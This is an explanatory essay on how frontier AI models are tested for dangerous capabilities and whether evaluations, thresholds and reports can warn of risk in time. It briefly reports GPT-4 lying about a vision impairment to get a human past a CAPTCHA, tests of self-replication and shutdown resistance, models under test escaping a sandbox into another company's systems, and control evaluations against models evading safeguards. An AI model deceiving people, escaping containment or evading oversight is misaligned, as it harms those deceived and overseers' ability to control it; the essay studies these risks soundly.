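# Can AI safety reporting give early warning of critical risks?

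## How frontier models are tested and reported on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human guidance. These tests, called capability evaluations, are meant to find dangerous abilities while there is still time to respond. Independent groups and government institutes test some of the same models. Developers publish many of their results, and some have committed in advance to stronger safeguards for models whose abilities pass a stated level.

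A test result can serve as an early warning only if the test detects the capability, the result reaches someone with the power to act on it (such as the executive who approves a release, or a government agency), it arrives early enough, and someone then acts. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a company may test well but tell nobody outside, or a regulator may learn of a capability in the week that criminals start to use it. Lead time is the time between the warning and the point at which the capability can do severe harm, and how much is enough depends on the response. A developer can close an account on its own service within minutes, but hospitals and power companies need far longer to replace vulnerable software.

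### Origins

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and, before releasing it in March 2023, gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC wanted to know whether the model could make money, set up copies of itself and resist being shut down, all without human help. ARC placed the model in a simple program loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own.

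That was a rule-out, a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and OpenAI acknowledged its weakness. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and never had the version released to the public, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version before anyone could judge the released model reliably. OpenAI released it anyway, so the finding applied to a weaker version than the one the public received.

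Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed turning such one-off exercises into a programme. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to building new AI systems, and proposed that developers use tests for them to guide decisions at every stage. Before a large training run, a developer would study weaker models for early warning signs. During the run, it would test the model at intervals and pause if the results were bad enough. After training, it would widen access step by step and report worrying results to other developers and to regulators. The paper also raised a serious objection to this scheme, which is that some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, so tests on weaker models would not reveal them.

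Companies began writing such rules for themselves, known as safety frameworks, in the same year. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for, what level of capability calls for action, and what that action is. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent nonprofit that grew out of ARC's evaluations team. The 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before sixteen companies promised to do the same at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

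### From threat model to published report

Testing under a framework begins with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm and by which steps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the same model can add very different amounts of risk depending on whether a novice, a trained expert or a state programme uses it, because each already has a different share of the money, skill and equipment the harm requires.

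In biology, for example, experts may judge that a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices from making a pathogen. The developer then looks for a test that stands in for that skill, such as a set of problems in which the model must work out why an experiment went wrong. Evaluators compare the model's score with those of human specialists. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, describes the usual inference that the obstacle probably remains if a novice using the model still performs well below expert level.

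The developer then compares the score with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. This is the least precise step in the process, because developers mostly state thresholds in words, for example as the ability to give significant help with a weapon to people who have only basic technical training, and no test score translates directly into those words. The translation relies on expert judgement, with a margin for error, and the Frontier Model Forum counts it among the hardest parts of the work. Some developers also set an alert threshold, a lower test result meant to be reached before the capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power.

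Companies set different requirements for when a model crosses a threshold. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs security controls and safeguards. A model rated "Critical" could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Safeguards generally include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, limits on who may use it, and protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Many developers separate the people who run the tests from those who decide what to do about the results, so that the testers are not under pressure to launch a product. The last step is to report to the public.

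Developers start with the tests that take the least time and money. Automated comparisons with an earlier model take days, and a developer may stop there if the model is well behind the frontier. Examining particular skills more closely takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating most of an attack with human participants is so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum suggests doing it periodically to gauge the general state of AI, rather than for every release.

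### Kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. A harmless example is a graduate-level chemistry question that asks which of four compounds a reaction produces. GPQA, a well-known set, consists of science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. Anyone with access can rerun such a test on each new model, so it is good for spotting sudden jumps in capability. But it measures knowledge, and a person who knows the answer may still fail in the lab. Question sets also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that the results can no longer be used to compare them or to rule out a dangerous capability.

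In an agent task, the model has tools and a goal, and must take a series of steps. A typical task is fixing a bug in open-source software, and the SWE-bench benchmark is a collection of such problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for example, reports that GPT-4o solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems on the first attempt. It scored 95% on OpenAI's own coding interview for researchers, but there a problem counted as solved if any one of 100 attempts succeeded. On tasks related to self-replication, it scored 0% over 100 trials, though it completed some of the smaller steps. On a few machine-learning tasks from METR, it failed in all ten trials.

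Zeros like these are less informative than they seem. If every trial had the same independent chance of success, 100 failures in a row would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and ten failures with a rate of up to about 26%. These limits account only for chance and assume that the testers got the best performance out of the model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangers however they choose. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts for GPT-4. One of them connected it to a literature search, a chemical database and a synthesis planner. The model then found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, which served as a benign stand-in for a dangerous compound. Others compared the model with search engines on questions about weapons and found that it shortened some research by several hours. Red-teamers can notice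 dangers that prepared questions don't cover, but their findings depend on who they are and are hard to compare between models. OpenAI acknowledged that its recruits were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with their other resources alone. Researchers might ask two groups of beginners to carry out a routine laboratory procedure, one with a model and the internet and the other with only the internet, and compare how many finish. CSIS reports two biology studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. (If 20% of the comparison group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54%, not 94%.) In the other, 153 participants did physical laboratory work,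 and models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages. The studies tested different obstacles, since the laboratory work comes after writing a plan.

All these tests depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step significantly improved its answers. Developers test versions with fewer safety restrictions because a model that refuses a dangerous question may score as badly as one that does not know the answer. Some also treat a result as valid only for a limited time, because users keep finding better elicitation techniques after release.

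### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities, what it can do, are different from its propensities, what it tends to do. A model that helps a criminal as instructed has a dangerous capability but no tendency to disobey. Another model may constantly ignore its instructions but be too weak for this to matter much.

An episode from ARC's work on GPT-4 illustrates the difference between a model's capabilities and its propensities. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. This exchange shows that the model could produce a plausible lie in pursuit of a task, but it gives almost no idea of how often the model would do so unprompted. OpenAI also said that it had picked its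 examples to illustrate particular concerns. To measure a propensity, testers need to find how often the behaviour occurs across many realistic situations, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it.

Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers assume the worst case and treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm when misused or when pursuing aims of its own, until they have strong evidence about its behaviour and strong controls on its use. This is why early warning has relied on capability tests. A correct finding that a model lacks the skill for an attack holds whatever the model or its users intend.

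### Two ways to be wrong

A test can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Misses can result from poor elicitation, a statistical fluke, or a threat that nobody thought of. The developer then releases the model with too little protection, and the published result may give others false confidence. A false alarm occurs when a test overstates what a model adds in practice. For instance, a well-run uplift trial gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to find for themselves. False alarms delay releases, block legitimate biologists and other users, and let less cautious competitors gain ground.

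Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *M* the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm. If safeguards would prevent the harm, applying them leads to a smaller loss on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, any probability above 1% justifies the safeguards. This is the reason for acting even when a test has only failed to rule out a danger.

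Nobody knows *M* or *F* precisely. The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing, which is easy to accept. Whether it is also worse than delaying a useful product by months is harder to answer and depends on the threat. Bengio and colleagues describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Hindsight does not settle the matter either, because when a developer heeds a correct warning and no attack follows, the outcome looks the same as after a false alarm.

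### Who publishes what

A system card is a developer's report on a model, including its safety tests and the developer's conclusions from them. GPT-4's was an early example. Outsiders usually first learn what the developer found from the system card. It can inform users and regulators, but it seldom gives them time to prepare because it is normally published when the model is released. The developer also chooses the tests and interprets the results.

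A risk report periodically covers the risk from all of a developer's models, including those used inside the company (internal deployment), often before or without a public release. These models would otherwise go unnoticed, since leading companies have systems more capable than any they sell. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which cover the danger that a model might work against the people relying on it, are forerunners of this kind of report. METR published outside reviews of two of them, in October 2025 and March 2026.

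Government institutes also publish findings. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, so it can show trends that a system card for a single product does not. In May 2026, it reported that the length of cyber tasks frontier models complete on their own was doubling every few months. Independent groups such as METR do similar work, but are limited by the access developers grant them.

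Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong. On July 21, 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Shevlane and colleagues envisioned developers also telling one another and regulators about alarming test results before any harm occurred. California and the European Union now have rules on reporting serious incidents, but Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that reporting was still too limited to show how well developers' precautions reduce risk.

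## Arguments for and against expecting tests to keep up

Before a developer decides whether to release a new frontier model, evaluators need a test hard enough to measure it. To warn of risks earlier, they must also infer from today's models roughly what later ones will do. Researchers disagree about how far either is possible. Much of the disagreement is about how regular AI progress is, whether particular skills arrive suddenly, and how much a low score proves.

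### Predicting capability from scale and simpler scores

Overall progress has been fairly regular. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and its September 2026 update gives 14. Before April 2024, the score rose only about half as fast, so a forecaster who extended that trend from GPT-4 would have expected a best score of about 153 in September 2026. That is 14 points too low, or about a year of progress at the current rate.

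Evaluators need forecasts for particular tests, and researchers have had some success in making them. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 publicly available models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the largest, a kind of general capability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. Within each family of models (versions of different sizes trained in the same way), this factor rose linearly with the logarithm of the amount of computation used in training.

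They then used the factors to predict accuracy on harder tests. If *a* is a model's accuracy and *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are its scores on the three factors, their equation is in essence

log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) = *α* + *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃,

where *α* and the *β*s are constants that they fitted to the data. This gives an S-shaped curve. As the right-hand side rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, accuracy goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Steady general progress can therefore leave models near zero on a test for a long time and then carry them most of the way to the top quickly. A forecaster has to work out from the small early gains when the steep part will come.

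Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve only to weaker models and predicted stronger models' scores quite well, including on arithmetic and word-unscrambling tasks that other researchers had cited as examples of unpredictable jumps. They also predicted GPT-4's overall score on two collections of agent tasks. In May 2024 they published forecasts for future models, and that September they found that the forecasts had held up on 20 new ones.

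This evidence is a limited guide to dangerous capabilities. Four months is a short test of a forecast, and the agent-task check used only one or two held-out models per collection. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since then have increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training run, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Older relationships between training compute and capability may therefore no longer hold. The method also needs some existing models' results on the harder test, so it can't help with a threat that nobody has built a test for.

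Forecasters also can't tell from a general index when AI systems will gain a particular skill. A 15-point rise could come mostly from gains in mathematics, with no improvement in laboratory troubleshooting. Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image.

Even a simple multiple-choice score is harder to predict than one might expect. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual science questions across five families of models. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose reliably with training compute for about 90% of the questions. The share of questions with a reliable trend fell to 40% when they measured that probability relative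 to the wrong answers, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. This is because a larger model may also give a wrong answer more probability. If the correct option goes from 10% to 30% while a wrong one goes from 5% to 35%, the model's mark drops from one to zero even though it has improved on the correct answer.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Shevlane and colleagues' worry about capabilities that emerge only at larger scale had an experimental basis. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities they called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then well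 above chance at 13 billion parameters.

One case shows how a model's failure on a test can mislead researchers. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance without the major redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

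*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent jumps in ability to the way tests are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a mark only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% and then 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% and then 59%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sudden gain in ability on the test.

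They tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored each answer by how many changes it would need to become correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

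Scoring does not explain everything, though. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two large multiple-choice tests with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the models' training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level.

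In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that chance affects whether a model of a given size learns a skill. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point, then tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, some runs learned to handle the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. The proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. But someone who trained one model at each size, as researchers usually do, could by chance see either a jump or a smooth trend. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it, and the split remained under a continuous measure.

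This makes early warning harder, because a developer that finds a skill missing in a single small model has not shown that another run at the same size would lack it too. Training many copies would answer the question, but it is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. Zhao and colleagues had to rely on toy models and partial resets, so it is unclear how much luck matters in the largest training runs. Two reviews, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), conclude that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

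For safety purposes, the two views differ less than they seem to. An attack that needs five steps fails if any one of them fails, so a dangerous capability may well appear abruptly in practice even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause. But if they are right, evaluators can anticipate it by measuring success at each step. A model whose success rate on every step has risen from 50% to 70% still fails at the whole attack most of the time, but it is plainly getting closer to succeeding.

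### Precursor capabilities

The search for precursor capabilities rests on the same reasoning. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, defines them as component skills a model must have to perform the dangerous act. For example, a model that cannot find a mistake in a ten-line program could hardly run a large software project alone. Apollo proposes ordering these skills by how close they bring a model to an unacceptable risk. Developers would report each one to government institutes as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert one another.

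The logic is sound in that a model cannot do something that needs five skills until it has all five, but this doesn't guarantee that the skills will arrive one at a time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the warning could fail. The time between a precursor skill and the dangerous capability might be shorter than the interval between tests. A common cause, such as a better training method or a new way of prompting, might also produce the precursor and the dangerous capability at once. Or a model that barely fails at every component might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt.

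The list of precursors may also be wrong. A model can do without a skill that looks indispensable if a software tool or a human accomplice can supply it, and evaluators can only list the components of threats they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that also trains on genetic data and notices biological dangers that people have missed. The argument from precursors is therefore strongest for familiar threats, where experts know the steps and which ones usually stop people. For these threats, how much warning a precursor gives depends on the size of the gap, which only experience with actual models can establish.

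### What a low score can prove

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with different prompts, tools or training. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

Their main example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common kind of memory error in software and succeeded in 5% of cases. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A more recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that, on the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's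 standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

Low scores can still be useful. A developer usually needs to know only whether the probability of a dangerous capability is low enough to go without extra safeguards, and a model's failure on a test can lower that probability a great deal if the elicitation was good. Suppose again that safeguards are worthwhile above a probability of 1%, and that experts put the probability at 10% before testing. If a capable model would fail the test only one time in twenty, a failure lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If poor elicitation would make a capable model fail half the time, a failure lowers it only to about 5%, and the developer should still apply the safeguards. The force of the lower-bound argument therefore depends on how much confidence evaluators can have in their elicitation,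 and Naptime is a reason for them to have less.

To assess misuse risk, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than an attacker would, not find everything it could do. They can use versions without safety restrictions and train them specifically for the task, which an attacker with an ordinary account cannot do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, but add that the advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, and that it may not hold against a well-funded state. The advantage also doesn't help with a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit.

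A low score can also mislead because the test was small. Evaluators typically put hundreds or thousands of queries to a model that will answer billions a day once it is in use. If each query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of 100 queries has about a 1% chance of producing one, while 100,000 queries from the public will almost certainly produce at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial remedy. For each test query, they estimated the probability *p* of a bad answer, which is often small but above zero, rather than recording only whether one occurred. They took the ten riskiest queries and plotted −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the number of queries needed to find one that risky. The points fell roughly on a straight line, which they extended to much larger numbers of queries.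 When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

Forecasting rare failures is useful because a developer could fix them before the public runs into them. The forecasts went up to about 1,000 times the size of the test and assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which determined attackers will not. They also concern a single model, and the method does not predict what the next one will be able to do.

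### How long a test lasts and how long it takes to build

In early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR told the news site Transformer that tests were saturating quickly and at an increasing rate (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the section about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

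Researchers have since made much harder tests, with mixed results. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned to be hard even for specialists. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set after launch and cut it from 50 problems to 43. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, while people could solve all of it. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% under the more generous conditions, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress under them.

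Neither test measures a dangerous skill, and people talk more about tests that models quickly master than about ones that stay difficult. Still, in both cases specialists tried to make a test that would stay difficult as models improved, and one of the tests did so for little more than a year.

If models improve fast enough, a test can stop being informative before its replacement is ready. Suppose a test is informative over a 20-point range of Epoch's index, so that every model below the range fails and every model above it succeeds. The best models would cross that range in 16 months if they gained 15 points a year, and in eight months if they gained 30. If developers started work on a replacement when the old test came into use and took nine months to build it, it would be ready seven months early in the first case and a month late in the second.

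Starting work on a test sooner helps only if its builders also make it harder. In nine months the best models gain about 11 points at the slower rate and more than 22 at the faster one. Suppose a test covers a 20-point range that starts just above the best models available when work begins. At the slower rate, it will stay useful for about seven months after it is finished. At the faster rate, it will be obsolete before then, so the builders would have to write problems for models well beyond any they could try them on. This doubling of the rate is hypothetical, but the index's rate did nearly double in 2024.

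Harder tests also take longer to build. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for tests that would resist saturation and give clear evidence of serious risk if a model did well. It expected such tests to require tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. The programme, which also covered research on evaluation methods, was to offer grants of $200,000 to $5 million lasting six months to two years.

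Much of the expense is human time. If a test has 50 tasks and three experts attempt each one to set a baseline, ten-minute tasks require 25 hours of expert work and three-day tasks require 450 days. Checking the tasks also takes time. Epoch reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had to deal with errors in 42% of the problems when it revised FrontierMath in June 2026.

AI already does some of this work. Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each dangerous substance they studied and another 100,000 sets of instructions for tests of unwanted behaviour, far more than a human team could have produced. They cautioned that their tests of unwanted behaviour used fairly small sets of artificial multiple-choice questions, and that a model's answers to these may not match what it does in open-ended use. Writing many easy questions is also a different task from writing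 a few that the best models cannot answer and establishing the right answers. AI might eventually speed that up too, but developers can use the same help to build the next model. Barnett and Thiergart expect that human evaluators could struggle to keep up if AI takes over much of AI research.

### Forecasts against results

If tests cannot reliably predict what is coming, expert judgement might be an alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, an AI better than nine in ten professionals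 in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Nobody can check those dates yet, but the experts have done poorly so far on shorter-range questions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 date could still be right, since models may master tests well before they can replace professionals. But safety frameworks depend on test scores, and anyone who planned safeguards around the experts' expectations would have had less time than they thought.

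Developers had been justifying releases with inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm. In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, told the publication Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", a period that has now ended.

In biology he was largely right. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Transformer had predicted that the argument would fail because models would be able to take dangerous actions. Instead, it failed in the weaker sense that developers could no longer show that their models couldn't. The laboratory trial that CSIS describes found no significant benefit from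 models of that year.

For other dangers, the argument lasted longer. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found that AI agents could reliably complete only some programming tasks of about half an hour, so developers could still argue that a model could not sustain weeks of harmful work by itself. Shlegeris did not say which dangers he meant or what would count as failure, so his prediction is hard to score more precisely.

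Some researchers conclude that capability tests need to last only until developers can show that their safeguards work, after which control evaluations can take over. In these evaluations, which Redwood was developing, evaluators assume that the model is trying to get round its safeguards and have people devise strategies for it, to see whether any succeed. Shlegeris compared this to a bank that expects a few dishonest tellers and arranges its security so that they cannot easily steal. Control evaluations depend less on finding the limits of a model's abilities, but evaluators must still play the adversary at least as well as the model could. When Transformer asked in early 2025 whether the field was ready to rely on control evaluations, Chan said that it was "not at all" ready.

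## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A developer that cannot predict when its models will become dangerous can still set alerts to trigger before they do. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built its safety framework around this idea more explicitly than its competitors. It published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026.

### How an alert is supposed to work

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Google sets each level by using threat models to identify the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. A model reaches the cyberattack level, for example, if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to increase expected harm "at severe scale". Other levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulating people's beliefs, and accelerating or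 automating AI research. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations to measure how close a model is to each critical level. A model that crosses an alert threshold might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer.

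Google has no fixed timetable for these assessments. It does one before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if they have improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer to be adequate, Google writes that it "may" test more often or adjust the alerts, but it does not commit to either or say what rate of progress would lead it to act.

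When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how near it is to the critical level, consults experts as needed and draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include moving the threshold. This can be sensible, since an alert that every model triggers gives no useful warning, but it also allows Google to respond to an alert by making it less sensitive.

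In a July 2024 talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said the company had made a firmer commitment to apply safeguards when the evaluations triggered (Phuong, 2024). She also said the tests were not ready for this role. The company lacked very difficult tests that would justify drastic action if a model passed them, and the link between its tests and the threats they represented was "very rough". Scores on most of the tests had risen by about 20% in the two or three months between two Gemini models, and a few weeks of elicitation had added roughly another 30%.

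Phuong noted that researchers had done very little work on estimating how long it would be before models that fail an evaluation reach an alert threshold. Her team was trying to measure partial progress. One method counted how much help, in bits of information, a model needed from a human to finish a task. If successive models needed less help, evaluators could extend the trend to estimate when one would succeed alone.

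### How much time an alert gives

Suppose that the danger depends on a quantity that doubles at a steady rate. If the doubling time is *d* and the alert is at a fraction *f* of the dangerous level, the notice is

*d* × log₂(1/*f*).

An alert set at a quarter of the dangerous level therefore gives two doublings of notice. The developer can't use all of that time, because a model might cross the alert threshold the day after a test and go undetected until the next one. The developer then has to build safeguards. The table uses invented figures of three months between tests and four months to build safeguards.

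| Doubling time | Notice from the alert | Left after 3 months between tests | Left after 4 months of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 89 days | about 6 months | about 3 months | about −1 month |

The doubling times are within the range that METR and others have estimated for the length of task that AI agents can complete. The same alert threshold leaves ample time at the slowest rate but comes too late at the fastest. The table shows the worst case for timing, in which a model crosses the threshold just after a test. On average, a model would cross it halfway between two tests, and the developer in the last row would then finish its safeguards with about ten days to spare.

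Testing every month would leave that developer a little under a month even in the worst case. The developer could also lower the alert threshold. To have exactly enough time, it would need to set the threshold at 50% of the dangerous level in the first row, 30% in the second and 19% in the third. A threshold at an eighth of the dangerous level would leave nearly two months even at the fastest rate. But a lower threshold triggers alerts for more models that are far from dangerous, and staff may stop taking alerts seriously if most of them lead to nothing.

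A single release could also take capability from just below the alert threshold to the dangerous level. If capability doubles every 89 days, a model released six months after its predecessor would be about four times as capable. Testing models during development reduces this problem, and Google does test intermediate versions.

On the other hand, a developer can delay a release until its safeguards are ready. Google's framework allows the general release of a model at a critical level only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. If Google follows this rule, safeguards that are a month late will delay the release by a month, and the public won't use the model without them. Delaying the release does not protect against theft of the model, a competitor's release of an equally capable one, or harm from the model's use inside the company.

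### A model of missed and late detection

The arithmetic assumes that a test will detect when a model passes the alert threshold as soon as it happens. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) work out what happens when tests are less reliable.

They put danger on a single scale, *y*. The true level of the most capable models at time *t* is *y*ₜ, which evaluators cannot observe. Evaluators know only *ŷ*, the highest level of danger that any test has detected. The function *r*(*y*) describes how sensitive the tests are at each point on the scale. The probability that the tests detect nothing above a level *y* is then

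P(*ŷ* ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between *y* and the true level. The higher this total, the less likely it is that all of those tests miss.

Testing can fail in two ways in this model. One is bias, the average difference between the estimate *ŷ* and the true level *y*ₜ. The estimate can only be too low, because the model assumes that AI systems always fail tests for dangers beyond their true level. The other is late detection. If *y*\* is a dangerous threshold, the probability that evaluators have detected the crossing is

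1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral now running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

When AI systems reach the threshold, *y*ₜ equals *y*\* and this probability is zero. It rises only as the systems move past the threshold, so a developer that waits for its tests to detect the dangerous level itself will always find out late.

In an invented example, the dangerous level is 80 and the tests have a sensitivity of 0.1 per point everywhere. When the true level reaches 80, the estimate will be about 70 on average, and an alert set at 60 will have an 86% chance of having gone off. If there were no tests between 70 and 80, the average estimate would drop to 60 and the chance of an alert in time would drop to 63%. A buffer therefore needs good tests inside it as well as enough width.

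Bova and colleagues simulated a range of such scenarios. They found that unless testers improve their tests as AI advances, the bias grows and thresholds are detected later. They attribute these failures to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between developers. Either can prevent evaluators from building up good tests, or stop the people in charge from acting on the results of good tests. They advise dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers. The nearer tests keep the estimate up to date, and the others limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

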